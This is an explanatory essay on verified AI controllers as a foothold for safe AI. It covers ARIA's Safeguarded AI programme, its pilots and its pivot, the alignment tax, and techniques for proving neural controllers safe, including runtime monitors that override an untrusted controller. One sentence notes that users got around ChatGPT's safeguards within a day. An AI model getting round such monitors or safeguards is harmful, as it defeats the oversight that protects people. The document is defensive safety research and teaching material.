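# Verified AI Controllers in Regulated Safety-Critical Markets as a Route to Wider Adoption

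## What is the bet on verified AI in regulated markets?

Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a computer can check, that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to some hand-written software, and a number of AI researchers now want to extend it to systems whose behaviour comes from training. Some of them plan a foothold strategy, or competitive wedge, in which a product wins a small market that needs its particular strength, then uses that position to enter larger ones. They would sell first to industries that already have to produce evidence of safety, such as electricity networks, aviation and medical devices. The rival is unverified general AI, meaning broadly capable systems such as large language models, which companies release on the basis of tests. Proofs take money and time, and a safe method can protect people only if someone buys it.

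### A battery on a local network

The example here is a hypothetical company with a large battery on a local electricity network. The battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) identifies deciding when to charge and discharge as one thing AI could improve. David Dalrymple was then running a research programme at ARIA, a British public funding agency.

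A controller is software that reads the state of the system, such as the charge in the battery and the voltage nearby, and chooses the next action, in this case how much power to take in or release. Engineers can write its rules by hand or train a neural network on past prices and weather. The trained version may earn more because it picks up patterns that nobody wrote down, but nobody can tell from its numerical weights what it will do on an unusual day.

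Unusual days matter because the battery shares its wires with other customers. Charging hard while the neighbourhood cooks dinner can pull the voltage too low. Discharging on a sunny afternoon, when rooftop panels are already exporting power, can push the voltage too high or overload a cable. So the network company sets limits, and the controller must never push the network outside them.

Proving that it never will takes a world model, a mathematical description of how the controller's actions and outside events change the system. Write $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $u_t$ for the battery's power and $w_t$ for what the company does not control, mainly demand and sunshine. The world model is then a rule

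$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

together with a set $W$ of outside events that it allows for. The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable: here, a set $S$ of states in which every voltage and every cable current lies within its limit. The property to prove is that, from any permitted starting state, $x_t$ stays in $S$ for $n$ steps whatever sequence of events from $W$ occurs. If the worst case is too harsh to plan for, the specification can instead bound a probability, so that the chance of leaving $S$ within $n$ steps is at most some small $\delta$. A requirement that Dalrymple states in ordinary words, "never let voltage drop below X level", becomes one inequality in the definition of $S$.

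A certificate is evidence that a small, trusted program can check to confirm that the specification holds. In Dalrymple's scheme, nobody deploys the system until a separate proof-checker has accepted its certificate. A controller that has a learned component and has passed this check is a verified AI controller. The proof holds only relative to the stated model, $W$. If a new housing estate doubles evening demand and $W$ does not include that, the network may fail even though the proof is valid.

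The network company may not care about any of this. It wants assurance, the documented evidence that a regulator or operator requires before a system may run. A certificate counts as assurance only if the people who grant permission accept it. They have this power in regulated safety-critical markets, where failure can kill or cause large damage and a public authority sets the conditions of use. Some of those conditions are already numerical. Dalrymple writes that nuclear standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year.

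### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of the idea. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, all prominent in the debate on AI risk, and specialists in formal methods such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. The framework combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the model, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure. The system itself can remain a black box. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people need to understand only the checker, the model and the specification.

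The framework is a response to how companies now vet their most capable models, which is by hiring people to attack them and running sets of test questions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this testing finds real faults, but they argue that failing to find a fault proves little. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. The comparison is suggestive, though better steel and regular inspection presumably also helped. The stronger argument is that test results depend on assumptions about future conditions. A million safe miles by a driverless car are evidence of a low failure rate only if future roads resemble past ones, and human drivers may become more aggressive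 around such cars once they are used to them.

A proof also rests on assumptions, but they have to be written down, where a regulator can dispute them. They can still be wrong, and the paper gives a simple formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Suppose the battery's controller acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability is about 97% for a day. Over a year of 105,120 steps it falls to roughly 0.003%, which is effectively no guarantee, though the real risk may be far lower than this suggests because many modelling errors do no harm. To guarantee 99% for the year, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in ten million.

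For this reason the framework adds safeguards beyond the proof. Operators would watch for signs that the model no longer fits, and could deploy a system for a limited period, after which it drops to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. Because nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, the system also needs a trustworthy backup. This resembles runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor checks an untrusted controller while it runs and switches to a trusted backup when needed.

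There is no sharp boundary between testing and proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to read, with standardised tests and automated searches for failures in between. They want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee, but they also recommend funding less demanding methods because nobody knows how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

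How widely the method can be used depends mostly on how hard the specification is to write. For automated controllers, writing one is routine. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, it is close to hopeless at present, because almost any fact about the world can affect whether advice turns out to be harmful, and people disagree about what harm is. The battery controller is therefore a favourable example, and the bet succeeds only if it leads to use in less favourable cases.

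### The alignment tax

Someone has to pay for the model, the specification and the proof. AI safety researchers call this kind of expense an alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the extra cost, lost performance or delay of building an AI system safely rather than without regard to safety. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara, describes the two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so there is no reason to build the unsafe one. At the maximum, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none.

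The usual reference for the term "alignment tax" is *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* dates to April 2020. Christiano distinguished between getting companies and governments to pay the tax, through persuasion or help with coordination, and reducing it with better technique. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, had earlier described the idea in terms of delay. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) says that aligning an advanced system takes extra code and testing, and rules out always doing things the fastest way.

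Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His examples come from the first generation of chatbots, so the figures are out of date, but the division has held up well.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned version of a model. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing ordinary training text back in repaired most of the loss. Leike proposed measuring this tax by the extra computing needed to catch up. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned version has a tax of 100%.

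A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work itself. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on model size, so it would have been a smaller share of the development cost of a larger model.

A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and reusing data and code later cut it to about three.

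AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. For the battery, the performance tax would be the profitable trades that a provably safe controller does not make. The development tax would be the modelling and proof, and the delay would be the time they add before the battery is connected.

Safety work can also make a product more attractive. In OpenAI's comparisons, people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Customers wanted a model that tried to help them, and alignment work produced one. The case for starting in regulated markets is that proofs might similarly make AI controllers more attractive to customers there.

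### Three links

The bet has three steps in sequence, and each can fail without the others.

The first is that verified AI adds little to the costs of buyers who must pay for assurance anyway, and may even save them money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conventional assurance for the battery costs 100 and a proof costs 130. In a market with no safety rules, the proof adds 130 to the buyer's costs. In a regulated market, it replaces the conventional assurance and adds only 30. If tools bring the cost of the proof down to 80, the buyer saves 20. This assumes that the regulator accepts the proof in place of the older evidence. If the regulator wants both, the buyer pays 230 and loses the advantage.

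Verified controllers may also improve performance. Dalrymple notes that grid operators keep spare plants running because they do not know in detail how close they are to a blackout, and that Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. A controller with a proven bound might let them operate closer to the limit, though the £3 billion is the whole cost of balancing, not the saving a proof would bring. *ARIA SAGEflex*, an Oxford project on batteries, electric vehicles and heat pumps, states on its page that a lack of safety guarantees keeps multi-agent reinforcement learning (many controllers that learn by trial and error to coordinate) out of industrial use. Because the project is explaining its own purpose, this is weak evidence that buyers would pay for such guarantees. Better evidence is what the authorities in power, aviation and medicine accept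 today, and whether unverified AI, perhaps with a monitor and a backup, can satisfy the same customers.

In the second link, sales and an operating record lower the cost of verification and build trust. Thorough testing has to be paid for again with every new system, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of the work on specifications and verification methods to be reusable, so that each further system costs much less to verify. The tools should carry over from one customer to the next, but it is less clear that the models will, since a model of one town's cables is no help in verifying an insulin pump. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, writes in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and hopes that AI tools will change this.

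Trust is a separate matter, because a proof has value only if people other than its producer will act on it. Years of batteries running without incident would reassure a network company, but it is uncertain how much they would reassure an aviation authority. The obvious places to look for both effects are earlier verified software, the proof methods themselves, and the experience of the groups that have already tried to sell them.

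The last link, in which verified AI becomes an acceptable substitute for unverified general AI in wider use, matters most for AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues claim that their approach could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out to answer the objection that the economy would adopt mainstream AI even if provably safe systems existed. Leike's post gives that objection some support. He argued that customers can switch between language models so easily that even a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive. He also observed that OpenAI's cautious image generator DALL·E 2 saw less adoption than rivals with fewer restrictions, though he conceded that the products differed in other ways.

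A verified battery controller cannot draft a contract, so verified AI would have to replace general AI some other way. One possibility is to build a proven system for each of many narrow tasks. Another is to use general AI but check its output. In one example from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, a language less prone to memory errors, with a proof that the two versions behave alike. The unverified model does the work and the customer relies only on the proof, which is closer to controlling general AI than to replacing it. Both routes require tasks that someone can specify. Ammann has meanwhile judged international agreement on deploying powerful AI only behind such checks less likely than it seemed in 2024, which leaves more for the market to do. Estimating how much the market could do requires knowing whether earlier verified software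 ever spread beyond its first regulated niche, and how much value verified AI would have to produce to offset the alignment tax.

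## Who has tried this strategy, and what became of it?

The most explicit attempt so far is Safeguarded AI, a British programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to back research unlikely to happen without it, committed £59 million to the programme over four years. The launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), gave the power grid as an example of where even small improvements could save a great deal, and put the cost of balancing it at £7 billion for 2022/3. That is roughly twice the figure Dalrymple later gave, so the potential savings depend on the year and on what one counts.

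### The objections Dalrymple set out to answer

Dalrymple wanted AI to do most of the labor-intensive work of verification. Some AI systems would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and others would search for proofs. A training process would turn a general model into a narrow controller that is easy to verify. He called the arrangement a gatekeeper because it would let an AI agent act only within the limits it enforced.

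Dalrymple organised his 2024 thesis around three of sceptics' claims and gave each its own part of the programme. One claim is that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. In response, he planned a modelling tool that experts who are not mathematicians could use on their own systems, such as power grids or epidemics. Another is that, even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive. To counter this, he aimed to produce a learned controller for a complex system, at least in simulation, with proven bounds on its probability of failure and better performance and resilience than uncertified controllers.

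The third claim, an objection about mainstream AI, is that even if provably safe systems existed, "no one would really use them". Dalrymple wanted to answer it with the example of an organisation that ran one in production.

One such customer would answer only half of the objection, by showing that somebody prefers a verified controller to current practice. The rest of the economy could still choose mainstream AI. Dalrymple hoped that a convincing demonstration would persuade scientists and governments that AI with guarantees could arrive soon enough, and earn enough along the way, for the leading developers to agree to use their most powerful systems only with such guarantees. He supported this argument with a simple game model. He did not expect sales to win over the rest of the economy, so ARIA's version of the foothold strategy was partly diplomatic, and the niche was needed more as a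 good example than as a growing business.

Under the programme's intellectual property rules, ARIA would release the modelling and proof-checking tools as open source so that anyone could reuse them, while the application teams would own the models and controllers they built for their customers.

Dalrymple originally planned to fund the applications last. After feedback on the first version of the thesis, he moved them up to second, so that customers' needs could shape the tools.

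### Choosing a first market

The thesis listed seven criteria for a suitable application, three of which concern whether proofs are possible. ARIA repeated the criteria with small changes when it invited proposals on 7 August 2024.

The problem should come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial, such as controlling one battery on one cable, to beyond the reach of present methods, such as coordinating every battery in a region. A team can then prove something useful early and offer the same customers more as its methods improve. The science should also be settled, so that the difficulty comes from "a lot of moving parts" rather than an unsolved question. Engineers agree on how current flows through a cable, so they can check a model of it. A regulator has no reason to accept a certificate based on a model that experts dispute. Finally, the system should be predictable in principle. If tiny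 measurement errors quickly grow into large forecast errors, the set of possible futures soon includes unsafe ones, and no useful bound remains.

The remaining criteria are more about whether a proof would be worth having. Automation should face serious barriers because people cannot rely on it, in a setting where failure would endanger safety or the operator's core business. This is central to the case for a niche, since a buyer who already trusts unverified AI has no reason to pay for a proof. Some method should also already do the job, even if it is approximate or expensive, so that a buyer can see what the new controller saves and can use the old method as a fallback.

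The economic value also had to be large. The thesis described benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the call's criteria included a total attainable value in the billions. Tools cost about the same to develop whether the first market is large or small, and success in a tiny market would not have impressed the governments Dalrymple hoped to persuade.

Finally, applicants needed data free of systematic bias, or a plan to deal with it. Dalrymple's example was a model of crime or social outcomes, whose numbers and structure can both be biased in ways that are hard to notice. A valid proof about a biased model would lend the bias undeserved credibility, and a first product is better off avoiding that dispute.

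None of the seven examines whether a public authority would accept a proof in place of the evidence it already requires, although the cost advantage of regulated markets depends on that. Applicants did have to identify legal and regulatory risks, and ARIA wanted each pilot to end with a credible path to deployment. But ARIA was looking for areas where trust was lacking, which only partly overlap with regulated safety-critical markets. Its list of possible applications included medical devices and autopilots, but also bus dispatch, construction schedules and personalised school curricula.

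ARIA's call excluded verified software by name. ARIA considered the field "highly suitable" for a simplified version of the method, because the specification already contains the world model and nobody has to describe parts of the physical world such as cables or weather. But AI researchers already thought verified software was possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible. It therefore kept the money for systems that act on the physical world, a restriction that lasted less than two years.

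### What the pilots did

For the first phase, ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams, who could work part-time. It sought both product developers and potential customers, who would explain their needs to the developers. The pilots were to run for 12 to 15 months and end by March 2026. The teams would study the customers, find data or simulators, write models and specifications by hand, and build a series of test problems for the rest of the programme.

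In a second phase, two to four full-time teams would use the programme's new AI tools to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. ARIA gave the budget for this phase as £8.4 million in the summary of its call and £8.2 million later in the document. The "stretch goal" was for an operator to be using such a system in practice by 2028, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The first phase could not show whether anyone would use a verified controller, because no team would yet have one to offer, so only the second could test the sceptics' last claim.

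Two of the pilots were at Oxford. One of them, SAGEflex, dealt with the battery company's problem on a much larger scale. According to *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding for power system applications*, a central computer cannot feasibly direct all the small devices at the edge of the grid, because the calculation and communication would be too heavy, so the project studies learned coordination. *ARIA SAGEflex* lists among the project's outputs a training method that accounts for network limits and uncertainty.

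Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker led the other project, which the university described in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). They aimed to provide quantitative guarantees for AI that analyses and automates business processes, using PRISM, a program that calculates the probability that a modelled system reaches a given state. They planned to test the method with industrial partners. Their application was quite different from a power station controller, but it fit ARIA's broad idea of a market that lacks trust.

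A third pilot involved a potential customer. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* records a project with the drug company AstraZeneca that began in January 2025.

The pilot project on medicine supply chains produced the most informative public account of what customers said. It was led by HASH, a start-up that helps organisations combine their scattered data into one model of how they work. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models, and identified and validated the most promising uses. ARIA does not say how many of the interviewees would have bought a system, or paid more for one with a proof.

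The company's leaders described the obstacles in ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview published in June, about three months after the pilots were due to finish. The founder, Dei Vilkinsons, said that companies' data is often messy or incomplete and leaves out the decisions that shape how a system works. A supply chain that managers draw as ten steps may have 50 steps, 20 branches and several emergency policies, much of which only experienced staff know. Without those staff, he said, nobody can build a realistic simulation or test whether an AI system is safe in practice.

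This is a difficulty for the bet, because much of the work lies in building the world model. A proof-searching AI can make proofs easier to produce without making it any easier to find out what a warehouse manager does when a shipment fails to arrive. Part of the work must also be redone for each customer, although HASH expects the general lessons from medicines to transfer to other fields.

Vilkinsons did make a good case for the need. Getting one name in a hundred wrong is a small embarrassment for sales software, but 99% accuracy is too low for a system that keeps hospitals stocked with drugs. His technical chief, Ciaran Morinan, added that large organisations differ in their appetite for AI and can be slow to change how they work. He hoped pilots would make the decision look like a "no-brainer", which suggests that many firms did not yet see it that way.

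Demand for models is also separate from demand for proofs. In May 2026 Vilkinsons wrote that HASH was working with chemical and drug companies to develop, test and deploy systems that were "Safeguarded AI-ready". The company's world models were already used for simulation, decision support and automation, among other things, and he wrote that HASH was excited about extending them to provide probabilistic proofs of safety. A firm could therefore buy a model from HASH and find it useful without ever asking for a proof.

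No operator is publicly known to have adopted a verified controller from the programme. In late 2026 ARIA still described HASH as building and testing with industrial partners, and Vilkinsons had said the aim for the year ahead was to move into real-world applications. The pilots did what ARIA had asked, which did not include adoption.

### The change of course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme first. It had paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals and planned to award a single £18 million grant to one non-profit organisation to develop the AI side of the gatekeeper. Applications were due on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the grant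 was meant to produce would soon arrive by default. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop, and the chief executive agreed.

Ammann confirms that ARIA moved the money to the tools for modelling and proof. A reasonable argument for this is that if general AI gets better at finding proofs anyway, a public funder does more good by building the tools it will use. Dalrymple also expected AI companies to train their models with these tools, because a proof-checker is harder to fool than a set of tests.

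He already had a different showpiece in mind, a formally verified firewall for the links between parts of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. These links once ran on dedicated wires and now often cross the internet. He said he turned to software because results come faster there than in physical systems, which matters if AI is going to change society sooner than he had assumed, and because the programme needed tools to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks on their own. Software verification also had a precedent in HACMS, an American defence programme once led by Kathleen Fisher, who was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

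In 2026, ARIA announced that it would not hold the planned second phase for physical systems, so it awarded neither the £8.2 million nor the £8.4 million. Existing pilots would run to their scheduled end, and a few with "exceptional progress" might get extensions. The AstraZeneca project may have received one, since Birmingham lists it as active until 30 November 2027, 20 months after the pilots were due to finish.

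Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. Her May 2026 thesis made the programme's new priorities official. It has two parts, tools and applications, instead of the previous three, and the applications begin with cybersecurity. Ammann no longer counted on an early international consensus, so she turned to making society more resilient and dropped the diplomatic half of Dalrymple's plan.

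ARIA's spending shifted towards cybersecurity. It opened a cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026, and by November it had committed £22 million to eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It had planned to spend about £14 million on both phases of physical applications combined. Further teams can apply for between £2.5 million and £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, several times what an average pilot received. ARIA requires the teams to work in eight-week cycles while a central group of attackers tests what they build, and it offers them help towards real-world adoption.

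The new projects also differ in using AI to write ordinary software and prove things about it, so the finished product, like the program translated from C into Rust, need not contain any learned component. Because a program's behaviour follows from its code, the teams don't have to interview 80 people to find out what it does, as HASH did.

Many users of ordinary software don't need a regulator's approval, so a proof doesn't replace any of their existing expenses. It can repay its cost for them only by reducing security failures.

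### Did ARIA stop for lack of demand?

ARIA did not say that customers had turned the idea down. Dalrymple's interview, which is about the speed of AI progress, does not mention it either. In its statement on the applications, the agency said that fast progress had falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI", meaning AI that could do serious harm as well as good, might not become openly available. That hypothesis helps explain the original plan. If companies had kept their most dangerous models away from the public, a gatekeeper could have been the way to let industry use them safely. Once anyone could use very capable models through an ordinary chat service, an operator no longer needed a gatekeeper to get access.

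Public bodies rarely announce that nobody wants what they are funding, so ARIA's silence about a lack of demand is weak evidence that demand existed. But there are some signs that ARIA had not given up on physical systems. It considered extending the best pilots, and Ammann still lists power grids, medical devices and industrial processes among the fields to enter as the tools mature. She expects mature uses to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If the pilots had found no interest at all, ARIA would probably have dropped these fields.

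The pilots give mixed evidence of commercial demand. AstraZeneca took part in one, which suggests that at least one large company thought the idea worth some of its time. HASH found industrial partners, and by May 2026 it was looking for more in manufacturing and other supply chains. But ARIA paid for the research, and none of this amounts to a purchase. A firm that joins a subsidised pilot may still decline to pay full price for a verified system or to let one run its operations. Neither ARIA nor HASH has published figures on what customers would pay for a proof, which is the most important missing evidence for the alignment tax argument.

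The sceptics' last claim therefore remains untested with buyers. On timing, though, ARIA's own reasons partly support the sceptics. The sceptics had predicted that the economy would adopt mainstream AI, and mainstream AI did reach the open market before the programme had a verified product. This happened because developers moved quickly, not because grid operators or hospitals preferred mainstream AI, since they never had the choice. But a foothold strategy has to work in the time competitors allow, and the programme, which planned to spend its first year or so on test problems and interviews, had less time than its designers thought.

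Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that December, so a new team would have only months to get from a proposal to an operator.

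## How is a learned controller verified, and what does the proof cover?

A neural network is a formula. In each of its layers, it multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, so the formula determines the controller's output for every possible input. Testing can't cover infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can calculate with a whole range of them at once.

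Proof before deployment means verifying the finished network before anyone connects it to the battery. The proof applies only to that network's weights, so if the company retrains its controller on a new year's prices, it needs a new proof.

### Bounding the output of a network

The most common bending function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A network with one input and two such units is small enough to verify by hand:

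$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

Suppose $x$ is the solar power on the battery's street and $y$ is the battery's charging rate, both in megawatts. The company that runs the wires wants a guarantee that the battery never discharges and never charges at more than 0.6 megawatts. The property to prove is that $y$ lies between 0 and 0.6 for every $x$ in the range.

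The simplest method computes the range of each operation in turn. Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so does the output of the first unit. The input to the other unit, $x - 0.5$, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference $y$ must therefore lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same $x$. For $y$ to reach −0.5, $x$ would have to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the other.

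Splitting the range of $x$ at 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5, the second unit outputs zero and the formula reduces to $y = x$, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, both units are active and $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. So $y$ stays between 0 and 0.5, and the property holds. The split helps because each half has an exact linear formula, where the two copies of $x$ can cancel. Plain intervals on the upper half would still give 0 to 1.

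Modern verifiers keep track of such cancellations without always having to split. They enclose each bend between two straight lines and carry the lines through the network, a technique known as linear bound propagation. For $z$ between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) lies below the line $0.5z + 0.25$ and above the line $\alpha z$, for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Putting $z = x - 0.5$ into the formula for $y$ gives

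$$0.5x \;\le\; y \;\le\; x - \alpha(x - 0.5).$$

The lower bound is never negative. The upper bound is 1 if $\alpha = 0$ but 0.5 if $\alpha = 1$, so a good choice of slope proves the property in one pass. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes a description of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that tightens bounds by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the free parameters in whichever direction improves the result. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

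In a larger network the straight lines are only approximations, and each layer adds its own error to that of the layers before it. Verifiers therefore combine bounding with splitting, a method called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole range of inputs and stops if they prove the property. If they don't, it looks for an input that breaks the property, which would disprove it. If it finds none, it splits the problem, either by cutting the range of an input in two or by treating the active and inactive cases of one ReLU unit separately. It then bounds each part, discards those where the property is proved, and splits the rest again until none remain or time runs out.

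Each unit whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce $2^{300}$ combinations, more than $10^{90}$. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verifiers can still work because good bounds let them discard most branches early, and recent progress has come from improving this step. The α,β-CROWN team told Kaulen and colleagues that its newest technique, which removes regions that cannot contain a violation, can cut running time by more than half on some control problems.

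### From one decision to a running system

A bound on $y$ is a statement about a single decision, whereas the battery's specification is about what happens to the local grid over time. To prove that, the verifier needs the world model as well as the controller. A very simple one is enough to show how this works. From here on, let $x$ be the voltage's distance from its target, scaled so that the permitted range is −1 to 1. The battery's effect is $u$, positive when it discharges and pushes the voltage up, and $d$ is the effect of everyone else on the street. At each step

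$$x' = x + 0.1(u + d), \qquad -0.2 \le d \le 0.2,$$

where $x'$ is the next value of $x$.

One approach, reachability analysis, calculates every state the system could be in after one step, then every state it could reach from those, and so on. The tools have to overestimate these sets, and the excess can build up. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a spacecraft-docking problem in which simulated flights looked stable, but the excess made the calculated set grow so large over the 40-second manoeuvre that a tool called CORA could prove nothing. Even when the method succeeds, the proof covers only the steps the tool has calculated.

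A barrier certificate has no such time limit. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets these conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ for every permitted starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- Whenever $B(x) \le 0$, also $B(x') \le 0$, for every $d$ that the model allows.

The system starts where $B$ is at most zero and no step can take it to where $B$ is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the battery, $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ works. Suppose the controller follows the rule $u = -2x$, which pushes back in proportion to the error. Then $x' = 0.8x + 0.1d$, so $|x'|$ is at most 0.82 if $x$ starts within its limits.

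If a neural network $\pi$ replaces the simple rule, the last condition becomes

$$-0.98 \;\le\; x + 0.1\,\pi(x) \;\le\; 0.98 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ from } -1 \text{ to } 1,$$

where the missing 0.02 at each end leaves room for the worst $d$. This is the same kind of question as the one about $y$. The verifier treats the world model as a few extra layers on the network and bounds the output of the whole. One set of problems in VNN-COMP works this way, with the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics in one network.

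Realistic systems rarely have such a convenient $B$, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, then verify it because training can produce an invalid one. Of the 12 such problems in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six. A refuted certificate does not show that the controller is unsafe, since another function might have worked.

Barrier certificates show that a system never leaves the safe region. To show that it also returns to its target after a disturbance, engineers use a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician who introduced the idea. It is a continuous function $V$ that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step:

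$$V(x') < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \ne 0 \text{ with } V(x) \le c.$$

The number $c$ sets the region from which the system is sure to recover. $V$ is like the height of a ball in a bowl, with the target at the bottom. For the battery with the simple rule and $d = 0$, $V(x) = x^2$ shrinks by 36% per step. With $d$ as large as 0.2, $V$ still falls as long as $x$ is more than 0.1 from the target, so the voltage approaches a band one-tenth as wide as the permitted range and stays there once inside.

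Either certificate is a proof about a model of the system. VNN-COMP's Lyapunov problems concern a small drone. To make verification easier, they replace the equations of flight with a neural network trained to imitate them. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. The proofs hold for the network, and applying them to a real drone would require a separate bound on how far the network's behavior can differ from the drone's.

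### Checking the controller while it runs

Runtime assurance is meant for controllers that are too large to verify in advance or that go on learning after deployment, which would invalidate a proof about fixed weights. The best-known design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) calls the untrusted controller the advanced controller, its backup the baseline controller, and the monitor the decision module. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module beforehand, and the advanced controller needs no certificate.

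The battery shows what the decision module has to calculate. Suppose that the voltage is close to its upper limit, at $x = 0.95$, the price of power is high, and the learned controller's output is $u = 0.8$. The worst case in the model is $d = 0.2$, so the voltage stays within its limit only if

$$0.95 + 0.1(u + 0.2) \le 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad u \le 0.3.$$

The monitor therefore cuts $u$ from 0.8 to 0.3. A strict Simplex design would hand control to the baseline instead, but trimming the command wastes less. Even with $d = 0$, $u$ would have to be cut to 0.5 to stay within the limit. The further cut of 0.2 is needed because $d$ is unknown.

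Looking one step ahead is enough here only if the battery can always make the correction the monitor requires. At $x = 1$ the monitor requires $u$ to be −0.2 or lower, which means charging, and a full battery cannot charge. The monitor therefore has to check whether the system can recover from the next state, and here it would have to keep some room in the battery. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about vehicles, whose inertia may make it too late to act by the time the next state is unsafe.

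For a complicated system, proving the baseline safe can be as hard as proving the learned controller safe. Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to prove the baseline safe. At every step, the advanced controller produces a command, and the baseline extends it into a plan that ends in a state where the system can stay safely for good. For the battery, a plan might be to sell power for five more minutes, then bring the voltage back to the middle and hold it there. The decision module simulates the plan, or calculates all its possible outcomes if the model includes disturbances. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

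Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the module begins with one safe plan, it always has one available, so the system stays safe no matter what the two controllers do. They also prove that the monitor never interferes if the advanced controller only gives commands from which the system can recover and the other two parts do their jobs as well as possible. The second theorem matters commercially because a monitor that rejected every command would be safe but useless.

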